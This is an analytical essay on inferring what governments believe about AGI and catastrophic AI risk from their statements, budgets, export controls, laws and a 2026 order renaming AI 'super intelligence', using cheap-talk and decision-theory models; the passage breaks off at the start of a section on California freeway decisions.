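# Inferring What Governments Believe about Advanced AI from Budgets, Laws and Strategies

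## What does it mean to read a government's beliefs from its actions?

To learn what a government expects from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), one can listen to its officials or look at its spending, laws, export restrictions and published plans. Its words and actions do not always match. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), that requires federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". But the government's office for testing advanced AI models gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, as the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

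The small budget may mean that Washington expects little from the technology, despite giving it a grand new name. The budget may also be small because nobody in charge of the money has thought about the technology, or because officials expect the companies to do the testing themselves. The question is whether governments' actions show different expectations from their words, and how confidently we can infer beliefs from actions.

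### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches people at most intellectual work, though the definition isn't settled. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while the company's agreement with Microsoft reportedly defines it by profits, according to the essay *AGI Hype*. *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (Salvaggio, 2025) lists other definitions. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, defines AGI as a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft defines it as one that can turn $100,000 into $1 million.

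Salvaggio traced how the definition of AGI changed during a single conversation between the journalist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, who advised President Joe Biden on AI. They first described a system that does anything a person can do at a computer, only better, and later one that can replace people in mentally demanding jobs, a definition that Salvaggio says would include a calculator. An official who expects AGI by 2028 may therefore have in mind a system as capable as a Nobel laureate or one that does clerical work very well, and those two expectations call for different policies.

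Superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. The word already had that meaning when Trump adopted it, and Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, describes his campaign as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art. The US government now uses "Super Intelligence" for everything that federal law already defined as AI, under an order printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. The statutory definition, summarised in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set, including a program that recommends films.

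Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes mass deaths, loss of human control or damage on a comparable scale.

Economists infer what people want from what they choose when they have alternatives, and call this revealed preference. A shopper who takes tea when coffee costs the same probably prefers tea. Revealed belief applies the same reasoning to expectations. Someone who leaves home with an umbrella on a clear morning probably expects rain. But this inference assumes that they carry the umbrella to stay dry, and they might instead be returning it to a friend. With governments, the assumption about motive is usually uncertain, because outsiders know no more about what officials want than about what they expect.

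### Four beliefs

People often ask whether a government "takes AGI seriously", a phrase that combines at least four beliefs: that AGI is near, that it would be decisive for national power, that it could be catastrophic, and that government can do something about it. A government may hold any of these without the others.

Buchanan is a clear case of an official who thought AGI was near but had no detailed plan for it. In Klein and Buchanan's interview *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming* (March 2025), Klein complained that people who predict the most transformative technology in history within two or three years become vague when he asks what to do about it. He noted that the Biden administration had kept nearly everything voluntary. Buchanan answered that one can consistently extrapolate the trends, conclude that the technology is coming soon, and still lack "the 14-point plan" for 2027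 or 2028. He made an exception for controls on chip exports, which he thought were a good idea on almost any assumption because they gained time.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong, discussing the Klein interview, took Vice President JD Vance's public line to be that AI will be extremely powerful and needs no safety measures at all. On this reading, Vance believes AI will be powerful but not dangerous, though the commenter allowed that he might privately think something else.

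A government can worry about advanced AI without believing it is close. In a reply to Ozzie Gooen's *Why don't governments seem to mind* (2021), a post about official passivity, one reader recalled an interview with Barack Obama and concluded that reasonable people in office see the case for concern but leave it for the next generation to deal with in twenty years or so. This is only the reader's interpretation of Obama, but the attitude is coherent.

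Finally, a government can be confident in its policy tools without having any view on AGI. The CHIPS Act of 2022 subsidised chip factories in the United States, and AI runs on chips. But Buchanan, in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, called it a supply-chain policy that Congress could pass "without believing in AGI", and he was careful to distinguish it from the export controls.

The biggest obstacle to inferring a government's beliefs about AI from its actions is that those actions also depend on what it thinks it can achieve. Suppose ministers are convinced that AGI is near, decisive and dangerous, but also that nothing they could do would help. They will do nothing, just like ministers who think AGI is science fiction.

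### What the evidence costs

Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if it costs the speaker nothing and commits them to nothing. A costly signal is an act that would be too expensive for an actor who did not mean it. Most of what governments produce about AI lies somewhere between the two and can be ranked roughly by its cost and by how many people must agree to it.

| Evidence | What it costs | Who must agree |
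|---|---|---|
| Statement | Almost nothing | The speaker |
| Strategy | Staff time; its promises bind nobody until money or a law follows | The departments it covers |
| Official forecast | Analysts' time, and some reputation if it fails | A forecasting office and its chiefs |
| Export control | Lost sales for home companies, perhaps foreign retaliation | A few departments and the head of government |
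| Budget | Money that other programmes wanted | In the US, both chambers of Congress and normally the president |
| Law | Long bargaining, and rules that are hard to undo | In the US, both chambers and normally the president; in the EU, usually the Parliament and the member states |

The number of departments or legislators who must agree to an action does not always indicate how much is at stake. A few departments can impose an export control without asking a legislature, even though it may cost the country's chip makers a great deal. A dozen departments can approve a strategy that commits none of them to anything. *America's AI Action Plan*, the Trump administration's 2025 strategy, mentioned screening orders for synthetic DNA, which is meant to stop people from buying the ingredients of a pathogen. *The current bottleneck is political will*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses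 this screening as its standard example of slow government action. Experts had recommended it for years and it is fairly cheap, but the US government had still not made it compulsory.

Executive orders fall low on the scale, since Trump needed nobody's vote to rename AI. Writing the American testing office into law takes much more support. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would do so, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). After leaving committee, a bill still needs to pass the full House and the Senate, and it needs the president's approval unless Congress overrides his veto.

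Several bodies shape a budget, and they may hold different beliefs. Around 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme that uses AI to speed up science. The White House also asked Congress for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, but both chambers refused, as FedScoop reported in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The request is evidence of what the White House believes, but the refusal is only weak evidence of what the appropriators believe, since they are slow to give any project more money.

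The more people must agree to an act, the less likely it is to be just for show, but they may agree for different reasons. One member of Congress could support chip subsidies for the factory jobs, another because of China, and a third because they believed AGI was coming. The vote count would not show their reasons.

### Who needs to know

Allies have a practical stake in the answer. A British minister deciding how far to rely on American tests of AI models would want to know whether the American testing office is so small because officials see little danger or because nobody fought to expand it. The stakes are higher for rivals. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that under both Biden and Trump the US government has used investment, executive authority and "regulatory inaction" to push American firms ahead in a race to AGI. Leaders in Beijing have more reason to hurry if they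 agree than if they see ordinary industrial policy.

Companies also rely on guesses about what governments believe. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, a page in the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes misplaced trust on both sides. People in AI companies expect regulators to fix the problem, while politicians assume that engineers will. The page's worst example is the head of Google, who considered the risk to humanity fairly high. He took comfort in the thought that people would rally as the risk rose, which depends on officials believing in it.

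Investors may soon face a smaller version of this problem. Trump has said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American listed companies, will make the term "super intelligence" mandatory, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). If it does, the term in a company's filing will no longer help investors distinguish companies that expect to build AI that surpasses human intellect from those that use AI for routine work such as sorting invoices.

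Voters can hardly judge whether a government is doing enough about AI without some idea of what it expects. In a Quinnipiac University poll cited by Hindustan Times, 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails. The same article attributes Trump's choice of a grander word for AI to the public's worsening opinion of the technology. That gives him a motive unrelated to what he thinks AI will become.

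### The puzzle of inaction

In 2021 Gooen, who said he was not an expert on government, noticed that several companies were openly trying to build AGI and that governments treated them like any other promising technology firm. He wrote that he would expect somebody to react if a company announced it was building a private nuclear arsenal. He tentatively suggested that officials saw the AGI claims as marketing.

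Others have since drawn the same conclusion. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reports a policy adviser's view that, as of June 2025, Congress generally did not believe the companies when they said they were working on superintelligence, with some important exceptions. That is one unnamed person's impression, relayed by writers who want Congress to be more alarmed. One LessWrong commenter on the Klein interview argued from inaction alone that the government "hasn't a clue", since anyone who understood the companies' claims would immediately nationalise or ban the work. This goes too far, because an official who understands the claims can also choose mild responses, as Buchanan seems to have done.

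A better test is how governments behave when nobody doubts their beliefs. Jackson Wagner, replying to Gooen, observed that officials also shrug at plans to settle Mars, replace state currencies with cryptocurrency and produce nearly free energy from fusion. If shrugging is normal, a shrug at AGI is weak evidence of what they believe. Another reader, Taymon, replied that governments do take seriously the parts of those ventures that they find plausible, such as SpaceX's launches and the use of cryptocurrency for tax evasion, and ignore the rest because they do not expect it to happen. On that account, the shrug does indicate disbelief. But Taymon conceded another of Wagner's examples. In December 2021, in the middle of a pandemic, governments were still neglecting obvious preparations for the next one, though they cannot have doubted that pandemics happen. Taymon could attribute that neglect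 only to incompetence.

Governments' short planning horizons are another possible explanation. Haydn Belfield, who works on AI policy, commented on the same post that transformative AI was several decades away, that governments plan badly over such long periods, and that they would pay more attention as it came closer. David Manheim was less hopeful. He expected that if governments had reliable news that aliens would land in ten years, they would quarrel and commission studies.

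Manheim mainly objected to treating the government as a single body that either minds or doesn't. The Defense Department is not allowed to publicly interfere in domestic business, and the FBI can enforce only existing laws. Officials in either could believe everything the companies say and have no lawful way to show it. They might also be watching quietly, which outsiders could not distinguish from inaction. *Whether governments will control AGI is important*, a LessWrong post, imagines a couple of officials visiting each leading laboratory and unofficially asking to follow its progress.

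Some observers don't think governments have been inactive at all. The AI Now Institute sees leaving the companies alone as a way of backing them. In March 2025, Salvaggio complained that policymakers were behaving as though AGI were imminent when most researchers thought otherwise. He relied on a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The question was about whether a method would work, not when AGI would arrive, so the survey supports his title less firmly than he suggests. Still, he and the LessWrong commenter drew different conclusions from the same interview. Salvaggio thought the officials had accepted the AGI story uncritically, while the commenter thought they had not understood it.

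Peter Wildeford asked Gooen what it would look like if the US government did care about AGI. Gooen's list included politicians talking about AGI in public, intelligence officers attending AGI conferences, early legislation, agency reports on possible scenarios and the recruitment of AGI specialists. By November 2026, some of this had happened. According to the Associated Press, Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force under his director of national intelligence and had asked his science advisers for a report on the risks. He was also talking about super intelligence in public at every opportunity, though public talk takes less commitment than anything else on Gooen's list.

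## What do officials' statements about AGI and catastrophe show on their own?

Officials' statements are the most plentiful evidence of what a government expects, and the easiest to produce. They can be informative even though officials can say what they like. People learn things from talk like this every day, and economists have worked out fairly exactly when they can.

### A model of costless speech

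The standard treatment is *Strategic Information Transmission*, a 1982 paper by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. In its model, a speaker knows something that a listener does not, the listener has to make a decision, and the two want slightly different outcomes. The speaker can say anything without penalty.

Suppose the head of an AI safety agency knows how dangerous advanced AI will be, on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (catastrophic). A finance minister knows only that every value is equally likely. He sets the agency's budget on the same scale and wants it to match the danger exactly. She wants it to be a little higher, by an amount that Crawford and Sobel call *b* and that the minister knows. If *b* is 1/20 and the danger is 0.5, his ideal budget is 0.5 and hers is 0.55. Each loses the square of the difference between their ideal budget and the one he sets.

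Exact, honest reporting would fail immediately. If the minister believed her figures, she would report 0.55 when the truth was 0.5. He would expect this and subtract 0.05, so she would add another 0.05, and so on.

Vague words are more credible. She might say "low", "middling" or "high", with each word covering a range of the scale. When the minister hears a word, he sets the budget at the middle of its range, which is his best guess. She will use the words honestly only if she is indifferent between neighbouring words at the border between their ranges, since otherwise she would gain by using the wrong word near the border. At a border *t* she wants a budget of *t* + *b*, which must therefore lie exactly halfway between the midpoints of the ranges on either side. Each range must then be 4*b* longer than the one below it.

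When *b* is 1/20, each range must be 1/5 longer than the last. Three ranges fit, with borders at 2/15 and 7/15, so their lengths are 2/15, 5/15 and 8/15. At the first border, 2/15, she wants a budget of 11/60. "Low" would get her 4/60 and "middling" 18/60, which are both 7/60 away. Four ranges cannot fit, because even if the first had almost no length, the other three would need 1/5 + 2/5 + 3/5, which is more than the whole scale. In general, *N* distinct messages are possible only while 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1.

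For two messages, that condition means *b* must be below 1/4. If *b* is 1/4 or more, her statements convey no information, so the minister should ignore them and set the budget at 1/2.

Below that point, talk can be quite informative. A minister who hears nothing has an average squared error of about 0.083. Three rough words from an agency head whose *b* is 1/20 cut it by roughly four-fifths, to about 0.016.

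Because she wants a bigger budget than the minister does, "low" covers a narrow range and "high" covers more than half the scale. If *b* rises to 1/5, only two words remain, with "low" meaning a danger below 1/10 and "high" meaning anything else. So the minister learns very little from an alarm raised by someone who benefits from alarm, but a lot from reassurance by the same person.

The model also allows a worse outcome at any value of *b*, in which the minister ignores everything she says. She then has no reason to choose her words carefully, so he is right to ignore them.

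In their 1996 survey *Cheap Talk*, Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin asked when a listener should believe a speaker who gives up nothing by making a claim. Suppose a job applicant knows her own ability, and an employer must put her in a demanding job or an easy one. If an applicant of low ability would be miserable in the demanding job, she has no reason to exaggerate, so the employer can believe what she says about her ability. Farrell and Rabin call such a claim self-signalling, because the speaker wants the listener to believe it only if it is true. If applicants of every ability want the demanding job, the employer learns nothing from the claim. They call a statement of intent self-committing if the speaker, once believed, wants to carry it out. An example is telling a friend which café you will be in so that you can meet.

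A government's warning to a rival that an AI model has escaped its developers' control could come close to self-signalling, meaning that the government would want the warning believed only if it were true. This holds if both countries would suffer from the accident and the sender would gain nothing from a false alarm. A ministry's claim that it needs more money because AGI is near is more like a job applicant's claim to be qualified when everyone wants the better job, because the ministry has a reason to make the claim whether or not it is true.

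Real officials differ from Crawford and Sobel's speaker in two ways. First, outsiders rarely know the size of an official's *b*, and sometimes don't know whether he wants to exaggerate or understate. Second, nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so an official's statement can at best convey what he expects, and he may only be repeating what someone recently told him.

### What officials gain

Strategic invocation means citing AGI or catastrophe to advance a separate aim, and strategic dismissal means playing them down to advance such an aim.

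The most obvious motive for invoking AGI or its risks is money, since an agency that says the danger is growing can ask for more staff. Another is deregulation. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, said its success proved Trump right to have cancelled Biden's executive order on AI, which he said had "hamstrung" American companies. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes the remark and is the source for much of the detail that follows. A third motive is to justify export controls, because the case for denying China advanced chips becomes very strong if whoever reaches AGI first gains a permanent advantage.

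Leaders also gain prestige by announcing the arrival of a historic technology. Trump's renaming order begins by placing America "at the forefront of a new technological revolution".

Financial markets give officials a reason to dismiss the risk of catastrophe. A treasury secretary who said that AI might kill everyone would probably move share prices, but so would one who said that the companies' claims about AGI were hype.

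AI faces a backlash in the United States over electricity prices and jobs, and in the Quinnipiac poll cited by Hindustan Times 73% of respondents said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. A government that backs the industry therefore has an electoral reason to talk about cures rather than dangers, and its opponents have a reason to emphasise the dangers. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, wrote that a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence should top her party's agenda "on day 1". She may well be frightened of superintelligence, but she would have had reason to write the post even if she were not.

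The race with China gives officials a reason to stress AI's power and deny its dangers, since admitting the danger strengthens the argument for slowing down. Some speakers redefine the danger as another country taking the lead. In an essay against safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the single greatest risk of AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. A researcher who counted mentions of "risk" and "safety" would classify both men as worried about AI.

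### How the race story reached Washington

Transformer, a publication on AI policy, traced the idea of a race with China from company lobbying into White House strategy. American fears began in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The following year, when Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate about the misuse of Facebook users' data, he warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones.

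Companies that sell AI to the military used the same argument. Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked for a fivefold rise in the department's AI spending and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment.

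The story so far was about AI in general. Transformer says three more ideas became popular in Washington after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022: that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got there first would dominate for good. Combined with the older story, these ideas produced a race to AGI. By January 2025, Axios reporters found that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials came back to China.

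The idea of an AI race survived the change of president, though several officials dropped the belief that AGI was imminent. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser in the Trump White House, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". To Sacks, winning the race meant having the world run on American technology. His view suits chip makers that want to sell to China, just as the idea of a race to AGI suits those who want to stop such sales. An official who speaks of "the AI race" could therefore hold either view of AGI.

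Some of the people who warned that China could overtake America in AI stood to gain a great deal from being believed. In 2017 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One of the officials later concluded that it was a sales pitch. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests of powerful models, warned that it would let China take the lead. OpenAI's comments on Trump's AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times and in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data.

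These people may also have believed what they were saying. Transformer concedes that some advocates are "true believers with legitimate concerns". Jason Matheny, one of the people behind the 2022 export controls, had studied existential risk at Oxford before he worked on the government's AI policy. Biden's officials said much the same thing when speaking anonymously as they did in public. They had less public approval to gain when they weren't named, though these statements still didn't commit them to anything.

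Altman could sincerely have believed that AGI was coming and still have had poor grounds for saying in his pitch that China had a secret project to build it. In the reported verdict, the official does not distinguish between these two claims.

When an official has a motive to say that AGI is coming soon, the statement is weaker evidence of what he believes, though the motive doesn't show that the statement is false or that he disbelieves it. Suppose we start with a 50% probability that an official expects AGI soon, and that 90% of officials who expect it would say so. If only 10% of the others would say so, the statement raises the probability that he means it to 90%. If a large contract or budget is at stake and 80% of the others would say so, the statement raises the probability only to about 53%.

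The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, is also suspicious of the people who warn of catastrophe. It argues that those who speak most about AGI's existential risks have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. The warnings could have had this effect even if all of them were sincere. Transformer has interests of its own. Its main funder, now called Coefficient Giving, also funded some of the think tanks that Transformer credits with shaping Biden's policy, so its criticism of that network deserves some extra weight. But the article also calls for cooperation with China on safety, which suits a foundation concerned with global catastrophe.

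Later speakers also need not share the motives of the first ones. Transformer reports that many influential people in Washington now treat the race as fact. A congressional aide who repeats the claim in 2026 may sincerely believe it while passing on a line that a contractor wrote for a hearing years earlier.

### "Already next year"

The European Commission provided a rare case in which the source of such a statement can be traced. In May 2025 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, spoke at a conference on the EU budget, two months before the Commission proposed its 2028–2034 budget. She said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we" thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050, but "now we expect this to happen already next year". Taken literally, her statement meant that the Commission's forecast had become about 25 years earlier.

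The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the Commission under freedom-of-information rules for the basis of the sentence. Combs reported in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* that the Commission eventually supplied its sources and quotations. According to the ICCL, von der Leyen had relied on remarks by three company heads: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, and Altman.

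On 10 November 2025 the ICCL wrote to von der Leyen, asking her to retract the statement and to evaluate such marketing claims diligently. It argued that the executives' claims about superintelligence and AGI were tied to their financial interests and were "not rigorous science". It added that by relying on them she was close to enabling a speculative bubble and might undermine the Commission's ability to regulate the companies.

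A defender of the Commission could answer that these men are well placed to know, since two of them run companies that build the most advanced models and the third sells the chips. The ICCL's remark that profit motivates them does not show that they were wrong or insincere, but it does suggest a large *b*. People who sell AI or its chips gain when governments expect a lot from it, whether or not AI is about to approach human reasoning. In Crawford and Sobel's terms, their optimism is the vague kind of message.

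The speech also added no information to what the executives had already said. If the documents give the real basis for the Commission president's prediction of human-level AI, it relied on statements by executives like Altman. Someone who heard both Altman and the president make the prediction might mistake them for independent sources.

Leaders of large institutions rarely write their speeches alone. Policy staff supply facts, a speechwriter looks for a contrast that the audience will remember, and other offices check the draft for anything embarrassing or contrary to policy. The jump from 2050 to next year works very well in an argument that a seven-year budget needs room for surprises. The staff can write and approve that line without asking whether the president herself expects AI to reason like a human being within a year.

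So the sentence is good evidence that somebody in the drafting process thought it was useful and that the audience would accept it. It is fair evidence that nobody with the power to delete it objected strongly. It is weak evidence of what von der Leyen expected, since she may have read it out as she would a trade figure. It is almost no evidence of what the Commission's own specialists expected, because the reported basis for it includes no forecast of theirs.

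Even the documents are imperfect evidence of her reasons. A list of sources produced in answer to a request shows what officials could find to support the sentence, and they may have found some of it afterwards. She may also have had other reasons, such as private conversations with the executives, that were never written down. Whether AI did approach human reasoning in 2026 does not show why she made the forecast either, since a forecast copied from someone selling AI can still come true.

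Her record on risk fits both readings. In 2023 she urged the companies to adopt a code of conduct for AI "as soon as possible", as either a worried politician or a regulator with an interest in a new field would.

### The order to say "super intelligence"

Trump's renaming of AI is more recent. On 22 September 2026 he told the United Nations General Assembly that the word "artificial" made the technology "sound fake", and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, used the new name at the Security Council the next day, according to MeriTalk. Trump then polled his followers on the name, but reports of the poll differ. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 65% of more than 50,000 votes on his Truth Social account were for "super" over "superior" intelligence. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, places the poll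 on X and gives the rejected names as "Extreme" and "Supreme" Intelligence.

He signed the order on 29 September, hours after discussing AI's risks over lunch with nearly two dozen Silicon Valley leaders. He and six companies also signed a voluntary accord on safety controls that day, but the order does not mention risk.

Its opening section claims that today's systems far exceed what people had in mind when American scientists named the field, that they "amplify human ingenuity", and that they increasingly represent "a new era of Super Intelligence". Agencies must use the new name in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits, and must not acknowledge the old one. They do not have to change earlier regulations, contracts or grants.

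The definition then undercuts most of what the opening claimed. The new name covers exactly what federal law already called AI, so the order gives even the government's spam filters a grander name without claiming anything new about them. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, finds that the order changes no statute, places no duty on private companies and carries no penalty. Trump went further than the order on 8 October, when he posted that the White House considered anyone who said "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY".

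The White House says it chose the new name for accuracy, and wrote in a fact sheet that the name "conveys the true capabilities" of the technology. Trump said that morning, "We don't want to hear artificial because it's not artificial. It's very powerful."

Reporters give other motives for the order. A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times and an article in Hindustan Times both trace it to AI's poor public image, and the Bloomberg report adds that voters showed their dislike of AI in the midterm elections. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*, Trump first suggested the name to ease industry leaders' concerns about the risks of unbridled development. Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Orwellian Effort To Force A ‘Mandatory’ AI Rebrand* (2026) attributes the campaign to "power, politics, and personal profit".

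If the aim was to make an unpopular technology sound better, the order is almost no evidence of what Trump expects AI to become. It may be some evidence of what the word means to him. People who worry about AI catastrophe use "superintelligence" for what they fear most, and a president who shared that fear probably would not have picked it as a brand. He may never have thought about that meaning, or he may have hoped to make the word less frightening.

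The most revealing document would be the proposed federal definition of Super Intelligence, which the order gave Kratsios 60 days to send to the president. The definition had to reflect the capabilities in the opening section. Kratsios also had to assess whether it should modify, expand or replace the existing definition of AI, and list the changes that other laws would need. A narrow definition would have required the White House to put in writing which systems it considers more than ordinary AI, while one that covered all AI would have confirmed that "Super Intelligence" was only a new name for it.

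The deadline was 28 November, and by 4 December there were no reports that Kratsios had submitted the proposal. He may still have done so, because the order does not say whether the proposal will be public, as Arnold & Porter points out. Either way, only Congress can change the statutory definition.

On the day of the deadline, Trump was focused on the Fox News host Shannon Bream, who had kept saying "artificial", and he announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would make the new term mandatory. Bream still said "AI" on air the next day. According to The Straits Times, the SEC could press companies through guidance or by questioning their filings, but a binding requirement would probably need formal rulemaking and could face a free-speech challenge in court.

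### Counting words after 29 September

Counting how often a government's documents mention "AGI" or "superintelligence" is a popular way to measure what it believes, but it has always been crude, because officials can mention something in order to dismiss it. Still, before 29 September 2026, American officials who wrote "superintelligence" were choosing a rare word over a common one, which gave some indication of what they had in mind.

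Since then officials have mostly lost that choice. The Navy's directive requires the new term in strategic assessments, reports to Congress and wargame documents, and gives commanders 30 days to check their websites and public releases and report back, according to Black Engineer's *U.S. Navy Mandates Shift in All Official Communications*. A historian searching the Navy's archive in 2040 could mistake this required change in wording for a new preoccupation with super intelligence among its strategists in the autumn of 2026. The State Department extended the wording to emails, speeches and official titles, according to DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026), *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*.

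Agencies also use the new term, super intelligence (SI), in routine statements that aren't about the future of humanity. Immigration and Customs Enforcement asked companies to build "SI-powered" surveillance for detention centres. The Department of Homeland Security announced that the Coast Guard uses SI to support its eleven missions. On 3 December the SEC's chief accountant published a statement on the responsible use of super intelligence in financial reporting (Newsroom America, *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence*, 2026).

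Comparing agencies with each other does not fix the method, because a count by agency would now mainly measure how quickly each press office follows instructions, and perhaps its loyalty. According to the MIT Technology Review report, agencies have adopted the new name unevenly. The Pentagon announced a project using the old name a day after the order, and recent press releases from the Department of Health and Human Services did not use the new one. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said "AI" in an interview on 3 October.

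For a count that starts earlier, archived copies from before the order are safer than today's websites. MIT Technology Review found that agencies had quietly swapped in the term on most of these sites, so a page from 2025 may now contain a word its author never wrote.

The order does not bind Congress, where the older meaning survives. On 23 and 24 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills to ban artificial superintelligence. According to The Standard, the House version defines it as AI that outperforms human minds in most fields or is able to destroy or disempower humanity. Reckless violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. An American document from that autumn may therefore use the term for either what the Navy has been ordered to praise or what several members of Congress want to ban.

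Spelling does not reliably separate the meanings. The order uses two capitalised words, but a Federal Trade Commission press release used "superintelligence" for the renamed technology, as did Talking Points Memo when it described Trump's preferred term. "AGI" may be a more reliable search term, since the order replaces only "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI", not "artificial general intelligence". But an official told to stop saying "artificial" might avoid that phrase too, and a fall in its use would then show only that he was following the instruction.

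## When does an action reveal a belief?

Actions take more commitment than words, but an official can cut a budget without explaining what they expect to happen. To infer that expectation from the cut, an outsider needs an account of how expectations lead to budget decisions. The simplest account treats a government as a careful buyer of insurance.

### The decision model

Suppose a government is considering a measure against AI catastrophe, such as a laboratory that tests new models for dangerous abilities. Let *p* be the probability that officials give to the catastrophe, *r* the share of that risk they think the measure would remove, and *L* the value in dollars that they put on what the catastrophe would destroy. Let *c* be the cost of the measure, including its political cost: the votes, favours and quarrels with industry that it would use up. The government funds the measure if

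*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*

The product *p* × *r* × *L* is the loss that officials expect the measure to prevent. If they refuse the measure, *p* must be below *c* / (*r* × *L*).

Suppose a safety measure costs $100 million and the catastrophe it guards against would cause $10 trillion in losses, equivalent to a million deaths valued at $10 million each. If officials think the measure would remove 1% of the risk, it is worth funding whenever the probability of catastrophe is above 0.1%, so refusing it implies that they consider catastrophe very unlikely. If they think it would remove only 0.01% of the risk, refusing it implies only that they put the probability below 10%. Officials could then turn the measure down even if they were badly frightened and put the probability at 9%.

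The table adds a case in which political costs bring the total to $1 billion.

| Share of the risk removed | Refusal at a cost of $100 million implies | Refusal at a cost of $1 billion implies |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | *p* below 0.1% | *p* below 1% |
| 0.1% | *p* below 1% | *p* below 10% |
| 0.01% | *p* below 10% | Nothing |

In the bottom right corner, even officials who were certain of catastrophe would see no gain from paying.

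A decision to pay gives only a lower bound on *p*, and that bound is often uninformative. For example, if the laboratory also helps domestic companies win foreign customers, and the government values that at more than $100 million, it will pay even if *p* is zero.

### Many explanations for one choice

An outsider sees one decision and must explain it with four numbers, but officials publish at most part of one. The same action fits many combinations of belief, goal and constraint, so the action alone cannot single out the belief. This is called the identification problem. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) describes the general difficulty. When people choose under uncertainty, their choices depend on both what they want and what they expect, and data on the choices alone can't separate the two.

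One of Manski's examples is the ultimatum game, a laboratory experiment in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money. If the other player refuses, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters took this as evidence that people care about fairness. Manski imagined six types of proposer by combining two motives (selfish and fair) with three expectations about which offers the other player would accept. Four of the six types offer exactly half, including selfish players who think that a smaller offer would probably be refused. The only type that offers less than half is a selfish player who thinks that even a tiny offer has a 50% chance of being accepted, and he offers a quarter.

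A government that spends generously on AI safety may do so because it fears the technology or fears that voters would punish it after an accident.

Manski's other example is that economists often assume students deciding whether to go to college consider their own ability when they estimate how much a degree would raise their earnings. If students ignore their ability, these economists can wrongly conclude that students don't care about earnings. Similarly, an analyst who assumes that ministers have read the same forecasts he has may decide that they are indifferent to catastrophe, when they have never seen a forecast.

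Economists usually assume that people's expectations are correct, so that only their preferences have to be inferred from their choices. Manski found this implausible, since ordinary people face the same difficulties as economists in learning the true probabilities. The assumption doesn't help with AI, because nobody knows the true probability of AGI by 2030, and officials' expectations are what has to be inferred.

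Manski proposed asking people directly about their beliefs. Since the early 1990s, economists have asked survey respondents for numerical probabilities of losing their jobs, becoming victims of crime or dying. A confidential survey could similarly ask officials for the probability of AGI by a given year. Officials could still give false answers without penalty, but they would have little to gain from doing so anonymously.

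### Freeways in California

The identification problem does not always prevent us from inferring priorities from decisions. In two papers titled *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy*, the economist Daniel McFadden tried to infer a public agency's priorities from its choices. McFadden (1975) set out the theory, and McFadden (1976) applied it to the California Division of Highways. According to a biography on Econlib, the work began in 1965, when a Berkeley graduate student analysing the state's freeway choices for a thesis asked him for help.

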